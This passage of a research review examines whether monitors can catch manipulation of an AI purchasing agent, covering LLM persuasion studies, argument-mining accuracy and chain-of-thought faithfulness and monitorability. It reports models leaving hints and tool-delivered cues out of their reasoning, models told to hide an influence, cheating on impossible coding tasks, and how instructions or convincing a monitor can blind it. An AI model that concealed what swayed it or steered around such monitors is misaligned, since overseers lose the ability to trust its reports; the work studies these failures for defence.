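Flattery raises a similar problem. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Llama 3.1 8B try to make another copy's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The targets played 3,309 characters based on real respondents to a US social survey. Every five turns, the researchers asked each target how important the belief was to it, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence for the cause.

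In one condition, the influencer promoted a belief that the target considered unimportant. In the other, it reinforced a belief that the target already held strongly. The researchers measured each condition's increase over a neutral conversation and subtracted one from the other. Reinforcement had the larger effect on every measure, and its effect also spread to related beliefs.

The influencers that reinforced a belief used flattery, agreement, emotional support, unverified claims and several other tactics. Every tactic worked better than neutral conversation, and none was best on every measure. Unverified claims are the obvious target for an argument test because a monitor can find where evidence is missing, whereas flattery and agreement may add no premise.

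A supplier could use the same approach by praising the purchasing agent for treating small businesses fairly, which the agent already considers important. The agent might then decide that paying promptly matters more than making a telephone call. Its trace would contain the same arguments as before, but a different one would win. A solver that took the ranking of arguments or their starting scores from the agent would accept the result.

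The two studies used small models, and the radicalisation study measured what a model reported while role-playing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. But in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found across 126,000 conversations that classic principles of influence still made newer reasoning models more likely to comply.

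A monitor's designers also can't assume that what persuades people will persuade an agent. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judging persuasive arguments gave more weight to staying on topic and to signs of credibility, while people gave more to novelty and emotion. A dull message that mentions an invoice number and the finance department may therefore be more dangerous to a purchasing agent than an emotional one.

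### How much a fault proves

A fault can still count as evidence. How much it counts depends on how common faults are in manipulated traces and in others:

odds after finding a fault = odds before × (share of manipulated traces with a fault ÷ share of other traces with a fault).

Without any manipulation, 45 per cent of the physics solutions contained an error. At that rate, finding a fault in a trace would multiply the odds that it was manipulated by only 2.2, even if every manipulated trace contained a fault. If one trace in 1,000 were manipulated, the chance that a trace with a fault was manipulated would be about one in 450.

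Paying invoices is easier than frontier physics, so suppose that only 5 per cent of ordinary traces contain a fault.

| Share of manipulated traces with a fault | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a faulty trace is manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 20 | 2.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4 | 0.4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 0.4 | 0.04 per cent |

In the last row, finding a fault in the agent's argument makes it less likely that the agent was manipulated. This could happen if skilled persuaders gave the agent a better argument than it would have written itself. Nobody has measured these shares for purchasing agents, and the persuasion studies give no reason to assume they are close to those in the top rows.

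The monitor also has to find the fault. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on the physics solutions. Without access to the correct answers, the best of them, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73 per cent of the solutions with an error and 4 per cent of those without. On average, the eight monitors flagged 62 per cent of the solutions with an error and about a third of those without.

What a monitor is told about the answer can strongly affect whether it flags a fault in the reasoning. When researchers told monitors that the wrong answers in a set of solutions were known to be correct, Fable 5 flagged only 19 per cent of the solutions, compared with 83 per cent when it was given no answer to check against. Giving monitors a wrong answer to compare with a flawless solution made them flag many more of the flawless solutions, usually blaming a particular step in the reasoning.

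A fraudster who convinces the monitor that the account is genuine may therefore also stop it from noticing the agent's mistakes. The monitor could guard against this by checking the agent's steps before it reads the supplier's message, and then checking the premises against the message and finance's records.

A company might want to hold a payment that rests on a faulty argument, whatever caused the fault. But as agents get better at reasoning, they should make fewer such mistakes, and fraudsters will have more to gain from planting premises.

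## Can arguments be extracted from a trace accurately enough?

For the tables in the last section, we assumed that the monitor had already turned the agent's trace into an argument graph without mistakes. But a trace is written in prose, and in the payment case it might read: "The supplier wants this paid into a new account. Policy is to phone first, and I can't see that anyone has. But they say finance already signed off, though I only have that from them."

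A reader who knows the case will recognise arguments A to D. *Argument mining* is the attempt to make a program recognise them, by extracting claims, premises and the relations between them from ordinary text. It usually has four stages:

- **Finding units:** The program marks the stretches of text that contribute to an argument. The second sentence contains two, the policy and the missing call.
- **Classing units:** It labels each unit as a claim or a premise.
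- **Linking units:** It decides which units bear on which others.
- **Labelling links:** It decides whether each link is a support or an attack.

The payment depends on the last sentence of the trace, which is also the hardest to mine. The program has to link the word "that" to the sign-off and recognize the sentence as an objection, even though it doesn't deny that finance signed off.

### How researchers score a miner

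Researchers compare the program's output with the work of human annotators. *Precision* is the share of the program's findings that are right, and *recall* is the share of the right answers that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a text contains 16 attacks, and a program reports 10, of which 8 are real. Its precision is 0.8 (8/10), its recall is 0.5 (8/16) and its F1, which combines the two, is about 0.62. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the different labels, so a rare label such as "attack" counts as much as a common one. For a monitor, recall on attacks matters most, because a missed objection can let a fraud through. The overall F1 can be high even when that recall is poor.

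Annotators don't always agree. Researchers measure their agreement with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. When annotators disagree, a program may score low only because its output reflects a different reasonable reading.

### Scores on essays, debates and abstracts

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks, 16 of them in argument mining, from 33 older datasets, and tests 11 models on them. GPT-4.1 had the best average macro-F1 on the mining tasks, 0.597, when given four worked examples in the prompt. Finding argument units in web discussions was especially hard, with a best score of 0.270 by a model trained for that task and 0.212 by GPT-4.1 without such training. The benchmark counts a unit as correct only if it begins and ends exactly where the annotators' unit does.

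GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on an easier task, deciding whether a text argues for or against a given thesis. It correctly classified 91.9 per cent of arguments from debate websites and 78.0 per cent of sentences about eight controversial topics, where "no argument" was a third option. Earlier kinds of neural network had reached about 45 to 58 per cent on those sentences. But the LLMs in the study still had trouble with implicit criticism, and "I only have that from them" is criticism of this kind.

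*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) attempts the whole extraction task. The system prompts a language model to list the units and pick out the main conclusion. Then, one claim at a time, it prompts the model to identify which other units support or attack that claim. The table gives the system's F1 scores out of 100 for finding links, alongside those of a 2022 system that Morio and colleagues trained for such texts.

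| Texts | New system, from raw text | New system, given the annotators' units | 2022 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 20.82 | 51.51 | 39.74 |
| Student essays | 0.41 | 22.88 | 55.72 |

The score of 0.41 mostly results from strict marking. The system's units rarely matched the annotators' word for word, and a link counts only if both its ends match. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted units that were about 60 per cent similar, F1 for finding units in the essays was around 0.82. But strict marking doesn't explain the score of 22.88, because there the system had the correct units and still linked them badly.

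The system did much better on 42 short textbook arguments, which averaged about 330 characters. A person judged whether the content matched. The system identified the main conclusion 92.5 per cent of the time, and in arguments where at least two units matched, 80.6 per cent of the links were correct. Only eight of the 42 arguments contained an undercut, the kind of attack that D makes on C.

### The optimists' case

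Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, think argument mining is already good enough to be useful. They point out that we can't observe how other people's brains reach conclusions, so we ask for arguments we can check, and they propose treating AI systems the same way. Their program turns text into a graph of supports and attacks, and a solver then works out which claims can be accepted together.

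Cakar and Kristensson report an F1 of 94.44 out of 100 for marking which words in student essays belong to an argument. They tested separately whether the program could identify how arguments relate, using about 290 short texts. Annotators had already marked the units in these texts, and the program had to label pairs of units as support, attack or unrelated. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 when trained on such pairs, compared with 0.71 when given only five examples. The trained version found 84 per cent of the 49 attacks in the test. The smaller model they chose for practical use found 70 per cent, although 89 per cent of the attacks it reported were real.

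The test also contained a far smaller share of unrelated pairs than a real document would. Half of the 434 test pairs were unrelated, and the trained GPT-4.1 wrongly linked 17.5 per cent of those. The program considers each pair in both directions, so a trace with 50 units has 2,450 pairs to label. If 75 of these were real links, the program would, at the same error rates, find about 60 of them and add more than 400 false ones. Unrelated sentences may be easier to dismiss when they are far apart. The program can also be set to compare only neighbouring sections, but it would then miss an objection that the agent raised much later.

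Their most useful idea for a monitor is the *fact node*. The operator writes a list of facts, and the program adds each one to the graph as an argument that nothing can attack, then searches the document for claims that a fact contradicts. In the payment case, the list might include an entry from finance's system showing that nobody has approved a change to this supplier's account. That fact would attack C even if the agent had never thought of D.

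Cakar and Kristensson tried this on one risk assessment that AI agents had written. They chose some of its statements by hand, wrote facts that contradicted them, and found that the program detected the contradictions. This shows the mechanism works, but not how often it would miss a contradiction or find one that isn't there. They didn't test it on reasoning traces or against a persuader. Fact nodes depend on the same labelling of attacks, since the program has to recognise that "no approved change on file" contradicts "finance already signed off".

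### One missing arrow

Small errors in mining can produce large errors in the verdict. Suppose a miner extracts all four arguments in the payment example, has an 80 per cent chance of finding each attack, independently of the others, and reports no false ones. The chance that it finds all three attacks is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With ten attacks, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent.

Some errors do no harm. If the miner misses the attack from C on B, the telephone rule still stands and the agent still waits. But if it misses the attack from D on C, the verdict reverses. The solver accepts C and D in the first round, since nothing attacks either, and A in the second. It approves the payment even though it has also accepted D, the objection that should have stopped it.

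To calculate how often this kind of thing happens, let *p* be the chance of finding each attack, and let f(*n*) be the chance that the solver accepts the first argument in a chain of *n*. The solver accepts that argument unless the miner finds the attack on it and the attacker itself stands, so

f(1) = 1 and f(*n*) = 1 − *p* × f(*n* − 1).

The fraudulent payment case is a chain of four arguments, and the solver should reject the first. The honest payment case adds a fifth argument, E, which is based on finance's own record and defeats D, so the solver should accept the first argument. All figures in the table are percentages.

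| Attacks found | All three attacks found | All of ten relations found | Fraudulent payment approved | Honest payment held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 34 | 3 | 45 | 31 |
| 80 | 51 | 11 | 33 | 26 |
| 90 | 73 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| 95 | 86 | 60 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 97 | 90 | 2 | 2 |

The first row corresponds to the recall of Cakar and Kristensson's smaller model. At that recall, the solver would approve almost half of the frauds, even though the agent had written down the decisive objection every time. The solver does worse on longer chains of attacks. If the miner finds 80 per cent of attacks, the chance of accepting the first argument approaches 56 per cent as the chain grows, whether or not that argument should be accepted.

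Even the last row may not be good enough, because when manipulation is rare, holding up 2 per cent of honest payments makes most alarms false.

A miner's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a miner that can't recognise an objection in one sentence will probably miss it in a paraphrase too. Suppose the agent stated D three times. If errors were independent, a miner that catches 80 per cent of attacks would miss all three statements less than 1 per cent of the time, but the real rate is probably higher.

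### How traces differ from essays

Most argument-mining datasets consist of finished texts, whose writers have already removed their false starts. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning traces instead. They found labels designed for essays didn't fit, partly because essays rarely show writers checking their own work. They therefore defined eight kinds of unit, including plans, assumptions and reflections, and 14 kinds of link between them. Besides support and attack, the links include checking an earlier step and abandoning one plan for another.

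Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces of maths, physics and chemistry problems, with two working separately on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for the kinds of unit and 0.92 for the links. People can evidently apply the scheme consistently, at least if they helped to design it and somebody has already divided the text into units. The best language models did less well, with an F1 of 0.865 for units and 0.646 for links. When people instead corrected 30 graphs produced by models, F1 for links was 0.869, but someone correcting a graph may leave a plausible mistake alone.

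Traces can also be very long. Those from the model QwQ-32B averaged 456 units on competition maths problems. A trace of that length has more than 100,000 possible links, even if links can run only from earlier units to later ones. Lee and colleagues had a model look for the links into one unit at a time, and they describe the process as costly. A trace about an invoice should be much shorter, but a company that checks every payment will have many of them.

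Self-correction is another difficulty, because a monitor that objected to every wrong step would mostly object to steps that made no difference. The reasoning models in the study checked a recent step about 19 times per trace. Of their wrong steps, 79.6 per cent had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4 per cent contributed to a wrong final answer.

The extractor also has to detect when the agent has given up an idea. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "maybe I could pay now and phone afterwards" and then turns to something else. A person would see that the agent had dropped the suggestion. But the agent never argued against it, so nothing in the graph attacks it, and a solver would accept it.

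A monitor that searched Lee and colleagues' graphs or Pirozelli and colleagues' graphs for circular support would never find any, because neither kind can contain a circle. In Lee and colleagues' graphs, links only run forward through the text. Pirozelli and colleagues' system avoids circles as it builds the graph, and if one still appears, it merges the claims involved into a single unit. Lee and colleagues' scheme has a label for restatements, so a monitor could restore some circles in their graphs by treating each restatement and its original as the same claim.

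Unstated premises are common in both essays and traces. Pirozelli and colleagues' system can use a language model to supply them, and two assessors gave its results on the textbook arguments an average of 2.86 out of 3. In the payment trace, the agent never writes that a regular supplier's word is good enough, although the step from the message to the confirmation depends on that premise. A miner that adds it makes it easier to see what D attacks. But the added premise is a guess, and the agent may have relied on a different one, such as that nobody would lie about the finance department.

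The study closest to the purchasing agent's situation is *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), which covers 100 traces of AI agents. Its graphs show how errors led to failures, not how arguments attack each other. Agreement between the automatic graphs and those drawn by experts was only 20.1 per cent for one type of causal link and 36.2 per cent for another. The experts found the task difficult because the traces were long and the causes were often unclear.

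Arguments may be easier to extract from traces about narrow subjects. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for puzzle-solving traces. Fixed rules extract a first list of claims, a language model adds any that are missing, and a further prompt removes claims that no sentence in the trace contains. Claims about a puzzle are easy to match because they can refer to squares by their coordinates. Claims about payments are less regular, but a miner could still look for account numbers, invoice numbers and names.

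### Checking the graph

A monitor could have another model review each graph before the solver uses it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this on 112 short texts with human-drawn graphs of three to ten nodes. They planted four kinds of defect, such as a duplicated label or circular support, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash review each graph three times.

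The model found 97 per cent of the circles and nearly all the other defects. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2 per cent of them its answer changed when the same request was repeated. An ordinary program found all the planted defects, raised no false alarms and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with almost three seconds for the model.

The false objections were more common for graphs with exceptions (13.8 per cent) than for graphs without them (5.6 per cent). Exceptions are undercuts, like D, and the model sometimes treated one as support for the argument it blocks. A reviewer that made this mistake about D might introduce an error into a graph that correctly shows D attacking C.

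Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact checks on every graph, then a solver, and using a language model only for questions neither can settle. This is sensible, but the exact checks cover only the form of the graph and whether its quotations appear in the text. None of the planted defects was a missing attack. A graph missing the arrow from D to C would pass if every field were filled in and every quotation were correct. Only a model or a person can judge whether the graph matches the meaning of the trace.

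They also suggest that the solver should flag any graph whose main claim is defeated, since this may be a sign of a mining error. For a monitor, it may equally mean that the agent acted against its own reasoning, which the acceptability test is meant to detect. Someone would have to reread the trace to find out which.

In their study, a model that could name an argument's scheme in its own words gave unsuitable names in 24 of the 112 graphs it produced. When it had to choose a label from a fixed list, it always used one on the list. A monitor that uses scheme names to look up critical questions should therefore give the model a list of schemes, although the model may still choose the wrong one.

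### Having the agent write the structure

The agent could also be required to write its reasoning in a structured form, which would leave less to extract. Chang and Chang propose one such form in *TRACE*, a record that an agent must complete before it acts. It has separate fields for premises and their sources, and for which objections attack which claims.

For the payment, the agent would have to enter "finance has confirmed the change" as a premise and give its source. If it gave the supplier's message as the source, a simple program could detect that the party asking for the money was also the only source for the confirmation. The program could then hold the payment even if the agent had left the objections field empty, and no miner would have to interpret "I only have that from them".

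A model or a person still has to decide what the claims are and which objections attack them. Chang and Chang acknowledge that their automatic checks verify "field consistency, not field truth". An agent that has been deceived might enter "finance department" as the source, and the record would still pass the checks.

A structured record can also make the agent's reasoning look better than it was. Chang and Chang work through the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better in maths. Their procedure divides this into the claim that these pupils score higher, the hidden assumption that the lessons raise their scores, and the conclusion that schools should pay for the lessons. It ends with a more modest argument that somebody could honestly defend. This is an improvement for a policy debate, but a monitor needs to know about the weak argument the agent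 acted on. The procedure does record how far the repaired argument is from the original, and a monitor could treat a large difference as a warning.

Whether the form still captures the agent's reasoning depends partly on when the agent fills it in. If the agent has already decided to pay, the form will contain a justification for that decision. If it fills in the form first, the questions may change its decision, and the form then shows how the agent reasons when it has a form to complete. Chang and Chang suggest removing a piece of evidence to see whether the verdict changes, and rewording the text to check that the verdict stays the same. They haven't yet run these tests, which examine the form's verdict, not what first persuaded the agent. An ordinary trace may be incomplete too, but the monitor should keep it alongside the form because it may contain doubts that the agent left out of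 the form.

With both documents, the monitor could take each premise on the form and ask a model whether anything in the trace casts doubt on it, without needing a full graph of the trace. To stop the fraudulent payment, the model would have to connect the sentence that contains D with one premise. If it did this 80 per cent of the time, the monitor would miss the objection in one fraud out of five, compared with one in three for a solver working from a mined graph with the same error rate. In the honest case, the model would also find D, so the monitor would still have to check finance's records before holding the payment.

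## Does the trace record what changed the agent's mind?

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the supplier's message and then writes only this: "The invoice matches our order, the amount is correct and payment is due. Pay." A miner could turn those sentences into an argument graph without a mistake, but the graph would lack both the claim that finance has confirmed the account and the objection to that claim. If that claim persuaded the agent to pay, a monitor could not tell from the graph.

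To measure how often the trace records what changed an agent's mind, researchers can choose the influence themselves in an experiment and then look for it in the trace.

### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, which Mirtaheri and Belkin adapted for their probes, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint presumably caused the change. A trace that argues for B on the merits and doesn't mention the professor has left out the cause.

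*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints like this changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The traces that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space.

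The method is limited because a trace that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the part it played, and because models vary from one run to the next, so a model that picked B with the hint might have picked it anyway. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example. A model that guesses among four options picks B 25 per cent of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks B in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 per cent of runs. The hint caused 80 of every 85 B answers. But a researcher who knows only the two totals can be sure that it caused only the difference between them, 60 of every 85, and can't tell which answers those were. The researcher can be certain about individual answers only if the model never picks B without the hint.

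### What twelve open models left out

Young repeated the Anthropic experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 300 general-knowledge questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

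Disclosure rates were lowest for "consistency" hints, which suggest that the model has already given a certain answer (35.5 per cent), and for hints that cite an expert's opinion (53.9 per cent). The purchasing agent encounters similar cues when the supplier's message appeals to the finance department's authority and when, on a later day, the agent finds its own note that finance has confirmed the account.

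A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the models' thinking with the answers they showed the user in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young counted a text as acknowledging the hint if it contained any of a few keywords, such as "professor" or "expert" when the hint was an expert's opinion. *Divergence* means that the thinking contained a keyword but the answer shown to the user didn't.

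| Keyword in the thinking | Keyword in the answer | Share of cases (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 32.4 |
| yes | no | 55.4 |
| no | yes | 0.5 |
| no | no | 11.8 |

Divergence ranged from 19.6 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most open model in the first study, diverged in 92.5 per cent of cases, so nearly all of its openness was in text that a user would never see. A monitor that reads only the agent's answers would miss a great deal. A monitor that reads summaries can detect the influence only if the summariser kept the sentence about the professor.

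Keyword matching is crude, though. The list for one type of hint includes "source" and the list for another includes "pattern", and either word could appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking. A trace can also mention the professor without showing that the professor's view decided the answer. The keyword count found no acknowledgement anywhere in only 2.4 per cent of expert-opinion cases, while a language model that judged the full traces in the first study found acknowledgement in barely half. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rankings of models are probably more informative than the exact percentages, but the rankings may also depend on the method.

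Young cites an older result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a fraud monitor because an agent that believes a false confirmation from finance would see it as helpful, and so may not acknowledge it in the trace.

### Influence that arrives through a tool

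In most of these experiments, the hint is in the user's message. But a purchasing agent encounters persuasion mostly in emails it opens or web pages it looks up, which reach the model as tool output.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test of whether the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought depends on how a cue reaches the model. The model helps with a decision, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals what the user would like to hear. The same text either follows the user's message or is returned by a tool. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

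A mention of the cue isn't enough to pass this test. The trace has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Gema and colleagues then calculate how often an answer follows the cue without any such statement:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision).

If the agent follows the cue in half of all answers and states that decision in 40 per cent of those, it follows the cue without stating the decision in 30 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6).

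All 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, though OLMo's gap matters less than it seems because its answers seldom followed tool cues. The models also followed a cue without saying so 3 to 21 points more often when it came from a tool. Every model was less open about a preference it had to infer from raw material, even though the models that Gema and colleagues checked could usually identify it correctly.

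This matters more for agents than the older hint studies do, because nearly everything a supplier tells the purchasing agent arrives through a tool. Results from user messages therefore probably make the agent's trace look more complete than it will be. Gema and colleagues also used GPT-5.6-Luna to monitor eight of the models. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was between 0.71 and 0.73. Adding the trace to the rest of the record raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message, but made no detectable difference for cues from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with the trace for both kinds of cue.

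Asking models to be more open doesn't reliably fix the problem. With a system prompt instructing them to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, the difference in unstated adoption between the two routes shrank for seven models and grew for four. For the three Qwen models, it shrank mainly because they became less open in their traces about cues from the user.

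Unlike the supplier's claim, which is a stranger's lie, the cue in FACE-Eval is the user's own preference, which an assistant may be right to follow. The researchers also wrote the tool call and collected only one response to it, so the test doesn't cover an agent that chooses what to open and works for many steps. They can't explain why the cue's route matters. Training may have taught models to treat tool output differently, or only to report it differently.

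In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) varied how openly a prompt tries to influence the model. In one task, a model chooses between two airlines, and the prompt mentions in passing that one of them has faced criticism for its labour practices. In a matched version, the user tells the model to act on that detail and hide that it did so. A monitor based on GPT-5, which was told what detail to look for, read the traces of seven models. The table shows the percentage of behaviour shifts for which the monitor detected the influence.

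| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 62 | 16 |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68 | 57 |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 60 | about 19 |
| Choosing a software library | 94 | 93 |

Models that were told to hide something usually wrote about that instruction. A manipulator who gives no instructions and drops a remark into an otherwise ordinary message is much harder to catch, at least in two of the four tasks. In the coding task, though, the models discussed the remark almost every time.

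An operator can make detection harder with sensible-looking instructions. Adding a system-prompt instruction to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing reduced detection in the two-option task from 16 to 5 per cent, while the models changed their choices almost as often as before. A company might well give its purchasing agent such an instruction to keep it focused.

### Steps that look important

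Even if the trace does contain an argument, the argument may have had no effect on the decision. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this step by step. They cut a trace off at each step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. The share of those runs that reach the original answer is the *value* at that point, and a step's importance is the change it makes:

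importance of a step = value with the step included − value just before it.

They call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes the value by more than 0.1.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences saying it might have made an error. The first time, it proposed to check the problem's setup, and the value didn't change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of one point, and the value rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8 per cent of steps in one set of traces from a small model.

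Du and colleagues then had language models read traces and pick out the steps that mattered. The best untrained model scored about a ninth of the maximum achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task scored roughly half of that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on traces that ended in a right one.

The same study also tested the effect of a hint on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which judged 100 real-life anecdotes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the author 37 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of its traces contained at least one consequential step. A hint in the author's favour raised the first figure to 95 per cent and lowered the second to 15 per cent. In most cases the hint had apparently settled the verdict before the model wrote anything, so a monitor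 that analysed those traces would be checking arguments that didn't decide the outcome.

This measure can understate a step's role. If a model would work out the same subtotal in every run, the step containing it scores zero, even though the answer depends on it. But the fall from 58 to 15 per cent is what one would expect if the model were writing up a decision it had already made.

Whether the text steers the answer also depends on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led to a correct answer, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered step wasn't controlling the answer. The table shows the percentage of inserted errors that led to a wrong answer.

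| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma solved the school maths almost regardless of what its trace contained. When the researchers changed numbers in a harder kind of arithmetic problem, the error carried through 64.5 per cent of the time. The pattern is less regular for the DeepSeek model, whose reasoning training seems to have made it better at recovering from errors. Some of the figures for hard reasoning are also too high, because they count cases in which human annotators found that the model had ignored the error. In a random sample, the annotators' corrections lowered the rate from 44 to 24 per cent, which was still higher than for the other two kinds of task.

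All three models are small, and the experiment shows only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes what happened inside the model. For a large model, deciding whether to pay an invoice is probably closer in difficulty to school maths than to the hardest problems it can solve. If so, the agent may be able to decide without relying on the trace.

### Monitoring without faithfulness

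OpenAI's researchers think critics ask too much of the trace, because a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace isn't fully faithful, but any monitor that can supply the missing fact can follow it. Conversely, a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

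Training can also affect faithfulness and monitorability differently. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to write shorter traces. They measured faithfulness by how much a model's trace helped other models predict that model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. Monitors could still usually detect when a cue had influenced an answer, except after very heavy compression of the traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that it may take thousands of words to explain a complex diagnosis but only one sentence to state that a user's suggestion influenced an answer.

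OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. They are of three types:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the prompt, as in the hint studies, and the monitor has to detect that the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** The model solves a problem with only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of those routes in the trace.
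- **Outcome:** The model does something that the researchers can verify, such as passing the tests for an impossible coding task, which requires cheating. The monitor has to detect it.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. For interventions, Guan and colleagues adjust the first share because they can't tell which individual answers the change caused. The monitor gets full marks on that share if it flags at least the proportion of answers that must be due to the change, which is 60 in 85 in the professor example.

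A monitor that read only the trace did far better than one that read only actions and answers. Longer traces were easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did little overall to make traces harder to monitor. A company could choose a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which gave similar ability and a more informative trace but cost more to run.

Asking the model afterwards whether it had used a hint also helped. The trace it wrote while considering that question gave the monitor more information than its reply alone. The purchasing agent's monitor could likewise ask the agent what convinced it that the account was genuine.

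These results are good for many kinds of misbehaviour, but persuasion is one of the exceptions. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a set of tasks that test whether a monitor can detect a model agreeing with a user to please them. Duzan and Cooper Stickland calculated the same score for influence without instructions and got 0.16 for choices between two options, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for exam questions and 0.81 for coding. They put the average for OpenAI's evaluations at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

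The score also does not depend on how rare the behaviour is, so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. In the earlier example, where one trace in 1,000 was manipulated, the detector would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, even though fewer than 2 per cent of its flags were right.

Researchers were still working out how to run such evaluations in 2026. The original method kept every question on which a change to the prompt seemed to have a positive effect. But if the change does nothing, about half the estimates will come out positive by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. In April, Guan and colleagues published a correction that uses some of the model's runs to decide whether the change had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. One evaluation had seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training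 run, but with the new method, too few questions qualified to support any conclusion about that stage.

A change that sways one model may not sway another, so two models' scores can be based on different questions. The process evaluations can't measure false alarms, because a model that gets a wrong answer may still have used a valid method. The outcome evaluations come closest to measuring what a company wants to know, but they need reliable labels. In two sabotage tests, monitors often flagged models that had tried to do harm and failed, and those flags counted as mistakes under the tests' labels. A capable model might also find an honest solution to a coding task that the task's designers believed was impossible.

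### Whether persuasion needs the trace

The strongest reason to trust traces applies to long computations. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text. An influence is much harder to hide when the model can't complete the task without writing out those steps.

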